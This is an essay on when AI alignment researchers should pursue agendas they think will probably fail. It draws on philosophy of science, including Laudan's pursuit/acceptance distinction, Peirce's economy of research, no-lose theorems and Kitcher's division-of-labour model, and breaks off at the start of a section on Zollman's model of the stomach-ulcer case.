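# When alignment researchers should pursue agendas they think will probably fail

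## Accepting a theory and judging it worth pursuing

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers in the field work on different agendas, which are sustained lines of research, each with its own problem, methods and account of how success would help. Suppose a newcomer has offers from teams on two agendas, and she gives one a 60% chance of working and the other 10%. The 60% agenda may well be the right choice, but the percentages don't account for how many people already work on each agenda, what she would have to give up to pursue it, or what anyone would learn if it failed.

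The percentages are uncertain. Nobody has yet built the systems that worry alignment researchers most, so every agenda relies on guesses about them. Some researchers assume that people can learn to read the inner workings of a neural network, the kind of trained program behind current AI. Others assume that weaker AI systems can reliably check the work of stronger ones, or that mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour are within reach. Well-informed people dispute all of these assumptions, and decisive evidence may not arrive until the systems exist. So researchers who have read the same papers can hold very different credences, or degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. The philosopher Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, explains credences through betting. Someone with a credence of one half would pay up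 to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 60 cents for a ticket on one agenda and up to 10 cents for a ticket on the other.

### Two ways to appraise a theory

In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists appraise theories, as Fischer (2025) recounts in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. In the context of acceptance, they choose which of several competing theories to treat "as if it were true", as researchers must when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the context of pursuit, they decide what to work on, and Laudan noticed that they often choose theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". The distinction answers a puzzle raised by Paul Feyerabend, which Fischer explains is called the problem of innovation.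 If scientists should use only theories that have passed demanding tests, then a new theory, which has passed hardly any, will never get the work it needs to pass more.

Peter Achinstein, another philosopher of science, listed what this work consists of, and Duerr and Fischer (2025) adopt his list in *Rationally warranted promise*: stating a hypothesis exactly, working out how it bears on other hypotheses, applying it to new subjects, and deriving and testing its consequences. For Achinstein, a person who pursues a hypothesis need not believe it or think it probable, and need not have raised her estimate of it after looking at its competitors. Our newcomer could do everything on the list for the 10% agenda without changing her estimate. She could write down exactly what the method would have to achieve, work out what it predicts about small AI models, and run the tests.

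Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, describes how many nineteenth-century chemists also worked with a theory they were reluctant to accept, John Dalton's atomic theory. Jöns Jacob Berzelius put great effort into determining atomic weights and publicised the theory's difficulties, because he wanted to find out whether chemists ought to accept it.

Cabrera gives further reasons to distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it. People can decide to write a grant proposal, but they can rarely decide to believe something. It is irrational to believe ten mutually exclusive hypotheses at once, but sensible to investigate all ten in the hope of eliminating nine. And a person can work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false. Philip Kitcher doubted that a lone truth-seeker could have reason to work on the less likely theory, since false ideas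 tend to lead to more false ideas. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory yields the truth that the theory is false.

### Weighing gains against costs

If credence does not settle what to pursue, researchers need another standard. Laudan held that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer in total. Duerr and Fischer object that this rate depends partly on how many people are working on the problems. General relativity advanced quickly in the decade after 1915, stagnated outside the mainstream of physics from about 1925 to 1955, and then revived. By Laudan's rule, physicists in 1940 should have judged it not worth pursuing. The same rule would count against a small alignment agenda because few people work on it.

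Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, had already proposed a more useful standard in the late nineteenth century. Peirce observed that hypotheses are abundant, but checking any one of them is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Scientists should therefore ask how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge out of limited resources. Peirce called this approach the economy of research. On Nyrup's reading, the likelihood of a hypothesis matters to Peirce only as one input to this calculation, and it can count for or against testing the hypothesis. Peirce would not have spent an afternoon on a stranger's claim to turn lead into gold. Yet he also thought that improbability could be a reason to test a hypothesis early, provided the test was quick, because refuting it clears the way for other ideas. Peirce also expected scientists to learn less from each further hour the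 longer they worked on one hypothesis.

Work connected with an idea that everybody has given up can still be worth doing if it requires few extra resources. In the late 1980s physicists tested the proposal that nature contains a weak "fifth force", about one hundredth as strong as gravity and with a range of around a hundred metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as refuted, but some of them carried on with the experiments. The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin, whose account Nyrup follows, explains that the apparatus was already in place, so further runs cost little, and that the runs could improve experimental technique and set limits on other departures from Newton's law of gravitation. Nyrup acknowledges the objection that these physicists were no longer pursuing the fifth force itself. Still, the case for the work did not weaken when their credence in the original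 hypothesis fell to almost nothing.

Duerr and Fischer turn Peirce's idea into a general framework. The pursuit-worthiness of an idea depends on how its expected gains compare with its costs. In the absolute sense, the question is whether an idea is worth pursuing at all, whatever else is on offer. In the comparative sense, it is whether one project deserves limited resources more than another does, and Duerr and Fischer give three rules for such comparisons:

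- If two projects take the same effort, the one with the higher expected gain is more pursuit-worthy.
- If two projects promise the same expected gain, the one that takes less effort is more pursuit-worthy.
- If they differ in both respects, which is the usual situation, somebody has to examine the particular gains and costs.

The newcomer's choice almost certainly falls under the last rule, which requires her to look harder but doesn't determine what she should conclude. As criteria for judging an idea, Duerr and Fischer propose the theoretical virtues we can reasonably hope it will display, such as explanatory power, coherence and the capacity to generate new predictions. They also count simplicity and familiarity as signs that pursuing it would take few resources. Competent people then weigh these considerations by judgement, without needing a common unit, and two careful judges may reasonably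 disagree.

This suits theoretical physics better than alignment, where researchers mainly hope for a safe AI system and explanatory power is at most a means to it. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer distinguish epistemic pursuit-worthiness, which counts only contributions to knowledge, from practical pursuit-worthiness, which also counts ethical, social and political goals. An alignment agenda could score well on the first and poorly on the second, for instance by producing discoveries about neural networks that nobody can use to make them safer.

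### When a negative result is worth having

How much a low credence should deter the newcomer depends on what failure would be worth. Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, writes the expected gain of an experiment with two possible outcomes as a sum:

expected gain = (probability of outcome 1 × gain from outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × gain from outcome 2)

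Suppose, using invented numbers, that success on either of the newcomer's agendas would be worth 10 units. If the 60% agenda fails, nobody learns much, and the failure is worth 1. If the 10% agenda fails, it rules out a whole family of methods, and the failure is worth 7. The expected gains are then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 for the 60% agenda and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 for the 10% agenda. Fischer doubts that anybody can calculate such values precisely and uses the formula only to support comparisons. The 10% agenda scores higher here only because its failure is valued at 7. If a success might avert a catastrophe, it is hard to believe that an instructive failure would be worth seven tenths as much.

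Physicists call the extreme case a no-lose theorem, which is an argument that an experiment will yield a substantial gain whatever its result. The best-known example concerns the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists proposed in the 1960s to help explain how certain other particles get their mass. Their theory did not predict how heavy the Higgs would be, and before the Large Hadron Collider started running, physicists did not overwhelmingly agree that it would find the particle. The case for looking rested on a calculation that Benjamin Lee and colleagues published in 1977. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability of some scattering events between particles called W bosons grows with energy until it exceeds 1, which is impossible. Adding the Higgs cancels the growth, but only if the particle is lighter than about 1 TeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. So an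 experiment that reached this range would find either the Higgs or some other new physics that kept the probabilities from exceeding 1. The collider found the Higgs in 2012.

The formula shows why such an argument makes credence matter less. Suppose one physicist gives the Higgs a 90% chance of existing and another gives it 30%. If a discovery is worth 10 and an exclusion 8, they value the experiment at 9.8 and 8.6, close enough for them to agree to run it. If an exclusion is worth only 1, they value it at 9.1 and 3.7. The gap shrinks as the two outcomes become closer in value, and it disappears when they are equal.

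Fischer sets three conditions for this reasoning to work: researchers must be able to carry out the decisive experiment with reasonable effort, the argument's assumptions must be plausible, and every possible result must matter to the field. Without the third condition, the reasoning could justify building a collider even if the team might learn only that a detector cable was loose. The search for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts partners for the known particles, had trouble meeting two of these conditions. Its supporters argued that the partners had to appear at accessible energies, because otherwise the constants of physics would need suspiciously exact tuning. That principle was never as well established as the rule that probabilities cannot exceed 1. When the partners did not appear, physicists adjusted how much tuning they would tolerate, and interest in the theory declined without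 a clear refutation.

Anyone who defends an alignment agenda that will probably fail by arguing that its failure would be informative should address the same three points. Such an agenda seems at considerable risk of ending up like supersymmetry. If it yields little after five years, its supporters can often say that it needed larger models or more people, and that claim is hard to refute unless they said in advance what would count as failure. A no-lose argument removes only the disagreement about which result is likely, so, as Fischer points out, it cannot help people who disagree about what the results are worth.

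### A dispute that mixed the two standards

The debate over string theory shows how much confusion follows when people argue at once about whether to believe a theory and whether to pursue it. String theory treats the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, and its appeal is that it might explain gravity and the other three known forces together. Testing it directly would take energies several orders of magnitude higher than any existing accelerator can reach. It also allows roughly 10<sup>500</sup> solutions, and nobody knows which of them describes our universe. Supporters and critics accept these facts but still disagree about the theory. In 2006 the physicist Lee Smolin compared string theory to intelligent design and blamed its popularity largely on groupthink and career incentives. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argued in 2013 that string theorists had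 quietly adopted a new scientific method that allows non-empirical support for a theory, such as the absence of any serious alternative.

Cabrera thinks that both sides conflate whether a theory is worth believing with whether it is worth pursuing. Dawid reports that string theorists have great "trust" in their theory and regard it as "viable" and "well-established". Each of these words could mean that they believe the theory or that they think it deserves a great deal of work. At times Dawid clearly means belief, as when he discusses when scientists are entitled to believe a theory. Smolin objects to people who believe the theory's conjectures more than the evidence supports, but this objection doesn't apply to people who only work on them. Cabrera argues that once the two standards are separated, physics needs neither a purge nor a methodological revolution. On this view, Dawid's arguments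 are reasonable grounds for pursuit. If string theory is the only live option for unifying the forces, that is a decent reason to work on it but a much weaker reason to think it true.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but it does not answer all of Smolin's criticism. Smolin also complained that physicists had failed to develop alternatives, and one can accept that string theory was worth pursuing and still think that too many people were pursuing it. Cabrera allows that sociological pressures may explain some of the controversy but does not try to estimate how much.

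Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology that many apparent disputes about which theory is currently best are really disputes about which will be best later, or about which questions matter most. If the same holds in alignment, a researcher's choice of agenda is a poor guide to her credences.

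### What to believe, what to work on, how to spread a field

Smolin's complaint about neglected alternatives is about a whole field, and neither a physicist's credence in string theory nor her choice of project answers it. There are three separate questions here, and the cases that follow bear on all of them: what a researcher should believe about an agenda, what she herself should work on, and how a field should spread its people across agendas. (One case adds a complication, since what researchers publicly endorse can also differ from what they believe.)

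Šešelja and colleagues offer a formula that helps to separate whether anyone should pursue a theory from whether a particular scientist should. It is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves the goals Z, where Y may be one scientist or an entire community. The newcomer can therefore judge that somebody ought to work on the 10% agenda but that she should not, because her skills lie elsewhere. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, had argued that science needs disagreement, since scientists who all applied the same standard would all make the same choice. Šešelja and colleagues reply that a shared standard can approve several theories at once, so scientists who agree completely about which theories deserve work can still work on different ones.

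A field also cannot find the best mix of agendas by ranking them one at a time. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a funder with four candidate theories. Judged individually, the first and third look most promising, the second somewhat less so, and the fourth poor. But the third would use up the whole budget, while the funder could afford the first and second together. Funding those two may then be the best choice, even though the third looks more promising than the second.

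Questions about whole fields are hard to test, because nobody can rerun the history of a science with its researchers spread differently across approaches. Philosophers have used models instead. Several of these are agent-based, meaning that they simulate many simple agents following rules and the modeller observes how the group behaves. A classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households of two kinds sit on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharply divided neighbourhoods emerge even when every household would have been content to be in the local minority. Duerr and Fischer note that scientists consider Schelling's model well worth exploring even though they know it grossly distorts its subject.

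In a model of science, simulated researchers follow rules that determine how they choose a theory to work on, what they learn from the work and whose results they hear about. The modeller runs the simulation many times, counts how often the group ends up with the better theory, then changes one rule and runs it again. This can show that a set of rules is enough to produce an outcome, sometimes an unexpected one, and can identify the rule responsible. It cannot show that real researchers follow those rules, or how large the effect would be in a real laboratory or field. A result may also disappear when the modeller changes the number of agents or the difficulty of the problem. An alignment researcher therefore has more reason to act on a result in favour of long shots, or of a wide spread of approaches, if it holds under such changes and she can identify a real scientific community that resembles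 the simulated one.

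## Kitcher's chemists: dividing workers between a likely and an unlikely method

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses simple algebra in an influential model of how a field should divide its workers between methods. It introduces the model with a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which means photographing how X-rays scatter from a crystal and using the pictures to rule out possible structures. Or they can guess at structures and build toy-like models of them. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays. The chemists are thoroughly rational, so they all use X-rays. "They are still working on the problem," because only model-building could have revealed the structure.

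These chemists all judged the odds correctly, but they made the mistake of choosing a method as if each were working alone. A few of them could have built models instead with little loss to the X-ray work.

### What one more worker adds

Kitcher describes each method by its return function, which is the chance that the method succeeds as a function of the number of people working on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each extra worker and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling represents the method's intrinsic prospects, meaning its chance of success if labour were unlimited. (There are exceptions. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that too many cooks may spoil the broth, as when a crowd of observers disturbs the animals they came to watch.) The simplest function with this shape is:

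p<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub>(1 − e<sup>−kn</sup>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the ceiling for method i, n is the number of workers, and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. If k is 0.05, the first worker takes the method about 5% of the way to its ceiling, and each later worker closes about 5% of the gap that remains.

Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. If n of the field's N workers use method 1 and the rest use method 2, the chance that somebody finds the answer is then the sum of the two returns:

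p<sub>1</sub>(1 − e<sup>−kn</sup>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − e<sup>−k(N−n)</sup>)

The best split follows from comparing marginal contributions. A marginal contribution is how much one more researcher on a method raises the field's chance of success, and for each method it is the slope of the return function. The slopes are kp<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−kn</sup> and kp<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−k(N−n)</sup>. As long as one slope is steeper, the field gains by moving a worker to that method, so at the best split they are equal:

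p<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−kn</sup> = p<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−k(N−n)</sup>

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln p<sub>1</sub> − kn = ln p<sub>2</sub> − kN + kn, and solving for n gives Kitcher's formula:

n = (kN + ln p<sub>1</sub> − ln p<sub>2</sub>) / 2k

If kN is smaller than ln p<sub>1</sub> − ln p<sub>2</sub>, the formula yields a number larger than N, and everyone should use method 1. So a field has more reason to divide its workers when it has many of them, when the methods respond quickly to effort, and when the methods have similar prospects.

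Suppose the newcomer's two agendas have ceilings of 0.6 and 0.1, k is 0.05, and 100 people work in the field. The formula gives n = (5 + 1.79) / 0.1, or about 68 people on the likely agenda and 32 on the unlikely one.

| Workers on the likely agenda | Workers on the unlikely agenda | Chance the likely one succeeds | Chance the unlikely one succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
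| 100 | 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.589 | 0.063 | 0.652 |
| 68 | 32 | 0.580 | 0.080 | 0.660 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.551 | 0.092 | 0.643 |

When all 100 researchers are on the likely agenda, the last of them adds only 0.02 percentage points to the field's chance of success. On the unlikely agenda, where she would be alone, she would add 0.49 points, about 24 times as much. She can switch while still believing that the unlikely agenda is a sixth as promising as the likely one.

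In a field of 20 people, by contrast, everyone should work on the likely agenda, because kN is 1, which is less than 1.79. The twentieth worker adds 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success there, but would add only 0.49 on the unlikely agenda. With these numbers, the field first gains from sending somebody to the unlikely agenda when it has 37 people. The newcomer's choice therefore depends on the size of the alignment field, and cheap AI labour could change it by adding workers.

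Assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed makes the unlikely one look better, because it then succeeds only when the likely one fails. Kitcher reports that dropping the assumption leads to qualitatively similar conclusions. In this example it does, but the benefit is much smaller. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the best split is 76 to 24, which raises the field's chance of success from 0.596 to 0.615, a gain of about 2 percentage points instead of more than 6.

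### Whether ambition can divide the workers

Kitcher first approaches the problem as a "philosopher-monarch" who can assign scientists to methods. Real fields have no monarch, so Kitcher asks whether scientists could reach a good split by themselves, and imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are ruthless egoists. They care only about the prize for finding the structure, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Joining a method is then like buying a ticket in a lottery that might not pay out: a chemist's chance of the prize is the chance that her method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. She moves from method 1 to method 2 if

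p<sub>2</sub>(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p<sub>1</sub>(n) / n

With the newcomer's numbers, nobody leaves the likely agenda. Each of the 100 people on it has a 0.60% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to the unlikely agenda would have a 0.49% chance. Even if a monarch imposed the best split, it would not last, because each of the 32 people on the unlikely agenda would have a 0.25% chance and could raise it to 0.84% by returning to the likely one.

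The outcome is different when methods respond very quickly to effort. If k is 1, five workers are enough to bring a method within 1% of its ceiling. If all 100 workers are on the likely agenda and one switches to the unlikely one, she has a 6.3% chance of the prize, about ten times her previous chance. Others follow her until 86 people are on the likely agenda and 14 on the unlikely one, where nobody can do better by moving. The field's chance of success rises from 0.6 to almost 0.7. Kitcher's general result for such methods is that prize-seekers settle near n = p<sub>1</sub>N / (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>), and that they can outperform colleagues who care only about using the best method.

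This result depends on k being large. At k = 0.05, the community benefits from moving one worker to the unlikely method once it has 37 members, but no prize-seeker wants to move until it has 123. The gap arises because a prize-seeker considers her share of a method's total chance of success, whereas the community's success depends on how much she adds to that chance. In a crowded method, her share can be decent even when she adds almost nothing.

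Many methods also need a critical mass of workers before they produce much. Kitcher represents them with an S-shaped return function, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Let s be the share of the workforce that brings a method to its ceiling, and let x be the number of people on the method divided by the number it needs, so that x = n/sN. (Kitcher uses the letter k again for s.) Then:

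p<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub>(3x² − 2x³) while x is below 1, and p<sub>i</sub> from there on

Suppose a method needs ten of the 100 workers. A worker who switches alone to the unlikely agenda takes it less than 3% of the way to its ceiling. Her chance of the prize would fall from 0.60% to 0.28%, so she stays where she is, although 90 of the 100 people on the likely agenda are adding nothing. But if three people switch together, each has a 0.72% chance, and others then have reason to follow. Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can take their graduate students with them when they switch, and he concludes that a certain amount of local autocracy can make a community more flexible. The newcomer has an offer from an existing team, so she would not be working on the agenda alone. She should find out whether that team still needs more people.

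The case for division weakens when methods need still more people. If each needs more than half the workforce to reach its ceiling, the field cannot get both there, though splitting its people may still be the best choice. If each needs the whole workforce, everyone should join the better one.

### Credit for coming first

Scientists do compete for something like Kitcher's prize. The sociologist Robert Merton documented in 1957 that science rewards the first person to make a discovery and gives later discoverers little or nothing, which is known as the priority rule. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way of dividing researchers among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little, such as developing a vaccine when one may be all that anybody needs.

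Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, reconstructs the argument by comparing two reward schemes. If every programme earned credit in proportion to its expected benefit, scientists would already spread out across programmes. If only the winner earns credit, as under the priority rule, more of them join the programmes with better prospects, and Strevens's analysis finds this split more efficient. The priority rule therefore partly discourages work on programmes that are unlikely to succeed, and it gives no general support to the view that a field has too few people working on them.

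Romero objects that the winner often fails to deliver the benefit. Journals award priority after reviewers check a paper's methods, but reviewers do not repeat the experiments. When a large collaboration tried to replicate published findings in psychology, only about 39% held up. In the late 2000s, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other researchers had cited the papers that failed about as often as the ones that succeeded.

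Ambition does little to correct such errors, because confirming someone else's result earns little credit and journals are reluctant to publish failed replications. Romero's main example is a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people remember words better if they practise them after the memory test. A team that repeated the experiment in three laboratories found no such effect. The journal that published Bem's paper rejected the team's paper because it did not accept direct replications.

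Kitcher's chemists don't face this problem because everyone in the story can recognise a correct structure as soon as somebody proposes it. Romero grants that this assumption is reasonable for the historical discoveries in physics and mathematics that Merton had in mind. Some alignment results, such as a proof about an algorithm, fit this assumption too. Others are more like results in psychology. If a team announces that its method makes an AI system honest, other researchers may need a long time to find out whether it does, and a field that rewards the first announcement will have too few people checking.

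Seeking credit can also draw scientists to popular projects. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines ways the priority rule can fall short, and *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) summarises one of them. Many projects have no objective measure of success for years, so until then a scientist's standing depends on what her peers think of her work. She avoids unpopular projects because colleagues may underrate her progress and her funding may end before she has indisputable results. Mainstream projects then attract more people than the best split would give them.

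Viola adds that funders can do some of the monarch's work of dividing scientists between methods, a practical point that Kitcher's model leaves out and that the philosopher Alvin Goldman had already raised. In 2014 almost eight hundred European scientists signed an open letter protesting that the European Commission was putting too much money into the Human Brain Project, an attempt to simulate a brain on computers, at the expense of cognitive neuroscience. Viola compares this to the choice between building toy models and taking X-ray pictures, except that here a funder was making most of the decision.

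Scientists also need time to switch methods. An expert in crystallography may need weeks of reading and new equipment before she can build useful models, and bigger changes take months of retraining. Viola concludes that a field should settle its division of labour mainly when it trains and hires people. In the worked example, when everybody is on the likely agenda, a researcher who switches to the unlikely one adds more than twice as much there, even if she is only a tenth as productive on it. Near the best split, where marginal contributions are almost equal, a modest difference in skill should decide where she works. The newcomer has the advantage of choosing before she has built up skills in either agenda.

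### Choosing between rival theories

The chemists choose between methods, but Kitcher's opening example concerns rival theories, where people's beliefs matter more. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence gave phlogiston a probability of 0.51 and the new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on whichever theory was more probable, the whole community would switch theories as soon as it heard the result. A monarch who wanted to find the truth would prefer some of them to switch more slowly.

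To work out when dividing is better, Kitcher supposes that exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, and compares results at a later "time of reckoning". If everyone has worked on the true theory, the community gains u<sub>1</sub>. If everyone has worked on the false one, it loses u<sub>1</sub>. Putting everyone on the more probable theory is therefore worth (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>)u<sub>1</sub> on average. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u<sub>2</sub>, provided that one theory overcomes its outstanding problems while the other has had a fair chance and has not. Otherwise it gains nothing. Kitcher assumes that only a true theory can overcome all its problems, and calls the chance that it does so, given enough workers, p. Dividing is then worth q<sub>1</sub>pu<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>pu<sub>2</sub>, which is simply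 pu<sub>2</sub>, because the two probabilities add up to 1. So the community should divide if

p·u<sub>2</sub> > (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>)·u<sub>1</sub>

If p is one half and u<sub>2</sub> is half of u<sub>1</sub>, the left side is 0.25u<sub>1</sub>. In the phlogiston example the right side is only 0.02u<sub>1</sub>, so the chemists should divide, and dividing stays better until the leading theory reaches a probability of 62.5%. But if acting soon matters so much that settling the question later is worth only a tenth as much as having backed the true theory from the start, the community should divide only if the leading theory's probability is below 52.5%. This gives people in alignment who expect dangerous systems within a few years a reason to concentrate on the leading agenda, because a field that spends those years finding out which theory is right may get the answer too late to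 use it.

The result also depends heavily on the loss of u<sub>1</sub> when everyone backs the false theory. Kitcher describes that effort as "completely wasted", which might suggest that it is worth zero. If so, the community should divide only if pu<sub>2</sub> exceeds q<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>. This condition fails even for the near tie over phlogiston if p and u<sub>2</sub> are as in the first example. Since q<sub>1</sub> is more than one half, it can hold only if p is above one half and u<sub>2</sub> is more than half of u<sub>1</sub>. When it doesn't hold, the argument for dividing the community requires unanimous error to be worse than stalemate. That is plausible if developers would deploy a dangerous system because the whole field wrongly believed one account of why it was safe, but less plausible if a failed agenda would simply leave them without a method.

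Kitcher gives historical examples of dissenting minorities that the wider scientific community had reason to welcome. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston into the 1790s, probably for longer than was reasonable, which gave the theory every chance to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move continents, as Alfred Wegener had proposed. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Wegener's theory anyway, and geologists later accepted that continents move. However, Kitcher picked these cases with hindsight and doesn't say how many people spent their careers on ideas that never recovered. Priestley and du Toit also advocated the theories they worked on, so their cases show that a field can benefit from stubborn dissenters, but not that people work well on ideas they expect to fail.

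### Working on a theory one thinks is false

Kitcher considers an obvious solution: every scientist believes the better-supported theory, but some pursue the other. Kitcher rejects this for a scientist who simply wants true beliefs, because pursuing a doctrine that is probably false "is likely to breed more falsehood". Nyrup replied that a reliable test of a false theory yields a truth. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, adds that a theory can be worth pursuing because it is testable or suggests new experiments, even though these features aren't evidence for it.

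Kitcher's own models don't support the claim about falsehood either. The chemists can tell at once whether a proposed structure is correct, so a failed method leaves them with no false beliefs. In the model of rival theories, a false theory never overcomes all its problems.

The claim has more force when tests are unreliable. Suppose a test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If researchers test hypotheses that each have a 60% chance of being true, about 4% of those that pass will be false. If each has a 10% chance, the figure rises to 36%. Romero's replication figures suggest that some sciences are in roughly this position. A researcher testing an unlikely hypothesis therefore needs stricter tests than colleagues testing likelier ones, and with them she can work on a theory she doubts without adding many false findings to the literature.

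Kitcher thinks it can be rational for an "altruistically rational" scientist to pursue a theory she regards as inferior, if doing so helps the community reach its goals. He doubts that many people are like this, and calls it an even more bloodless ideal than the one historians and sociologists already criticise. He also declines to remove the problem by defining rationality as altruism. But an alignment researcher whose main aim is that somebody should make advanced AI safe could meet the ideal fairly easily, without changing her credences. In the example with k = 0.05, altruists who move one at a time, each going where she adds more, end up at the best split of 68 to 32, which prize-seekers never reach. The altruists need to know how many people are already on each agenda, and they need some idea of the return functions.

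Chemists facing odds of 0.51 to 0.49 also might not all back the same theory. With evidence so evenly balanced, a reasonable person might suspend judgement and be happy to explore either. This objection works well against the phlogiston story, but less well for the newcomer, who thinks one agenda six times as promising as the other, or for a geologist in 1930 who found the case against moving continents convincing. Suspending judgement also leaves open how many people should work on each theory, and even undecided scientists could copy one another and all choose the same theory.

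### Nobody knows the return functions

Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, argues that Kitcher and Strevens unknowingly assume in their models that people can predict the results of future research reasonably well. Kitcher gives no method for finding the probabilities, and without them nobody can use the formula to decide where to work. Strevens concedes that if nobody knows the prospects of the rival programmes, "optimality may be out of reach".

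Shaw draws on Feyerabend to explain why such predictions are hard. Scientists abandon ideas before fully exploring them, and some of those ideas later return and succeed, so any estimate of what an idea will yield has to include a time frame. It can also be unclear which problem a piece of research will help solve. In 1910 the study of how hot bodies radiate belonged to quantum mechanics, but it later proved essential for understanding climate change.

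Expert panels can't reliably supply the missing probabilities. Shaw cites an analysis of 32,546 applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which a proposal's novelty contributed 1.4 points to its assessment, compared with 6.7 for its significance. He also cites studies in which reviewers seldom agreed with one another. Shaw thinks forecasts can guide some funding when a problem is urgent, and that they work reasonably well for routine research within an established framework. Alignment may be urgent, which would be a reason to use forecasts, but it has no established framework, so its researchers have little reason to expect those forecasts to be accurate.

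Kitcher anticipated part of this objection. Scientists already have a rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method, or that it won't succeed unless enough people work on it. The model replaces these judgements with numbers. Philosophers idealise in the same way when they assign exact probabilities to theories.

The strength of this defence depends on which number is wrong. Suppose the field splits its 100 people 68 to 32 because it gives the unlikely agenda a ceiling of 0.1, when the true figure is 0.05. The best split would have been 75 to 25, and the mistake lowers the chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points. If instead the ceilings are right but k is really 0.01, both agendas respond to effort five times more slowly than everyone thought. All 100 people should then have been on the likely agenda, and splitting them 68 to 32 lowers the chance of success from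 0.379 to 0.323.

Rough credences are therefore good enough for this purpose, but k may need a more precise estimate. Researchers argue a great deal about which agendas will work. They would also need to ask how much the last ten people to join an agenda have added. Two researchers who agree on every credence should still choose differently if they disagree about that.

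## The stomach ulcer case and Zollman's model of early consensus

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, and nothing they learn changes those odds. In real fields, people revise their credences as results come in, and most results concern approaches that somebody is working on. If everyone abandons an approach after a few bad results, nobody is left to discover that those results were misleading. Philosophers of science often illustrate this danger with the history of research on stomach ulcers, in which doctors spent decades treating the wrong cause. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulations to study what kind of scientific community would be less likely to make such a mistake.

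### The standard history

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the 1870s some researchers proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, and at about the same time others began to blame excess stomach acid. Both ideas had some supporting evidence. By 1900 at least four researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans or other mammals, and in 1915 doctors found that antacids relieved the symptoms of ulcers.

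On the standard account, scientists took both hypotheses seriously until 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people. About a fifth were healthy, and the rest had stomach or bowel complaints (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*). Palmer found no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs and concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. Research on stomach bacteria then stopped for about twenty years, "as if frozen in ice", as Fukuda and colleagues later put it.

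Palmer had used a stain that does not show these bacteria well, and hardly anyone checked his result. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but could not get the results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. By the late 1970s specialists were admitting that acid-reducing treatments controlled ulcers without curing them. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a sample from a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall, frustrated that nobody believed them, drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. Other researchers replicated their findings, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

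The case interests philosophers because no individual doctor in it seems unreasonable. A large and apparently careful study contradicted a few small ones, and people believed the large one. If the acid hypothesis had been correct, we would praise them for it.

### Two slot machines

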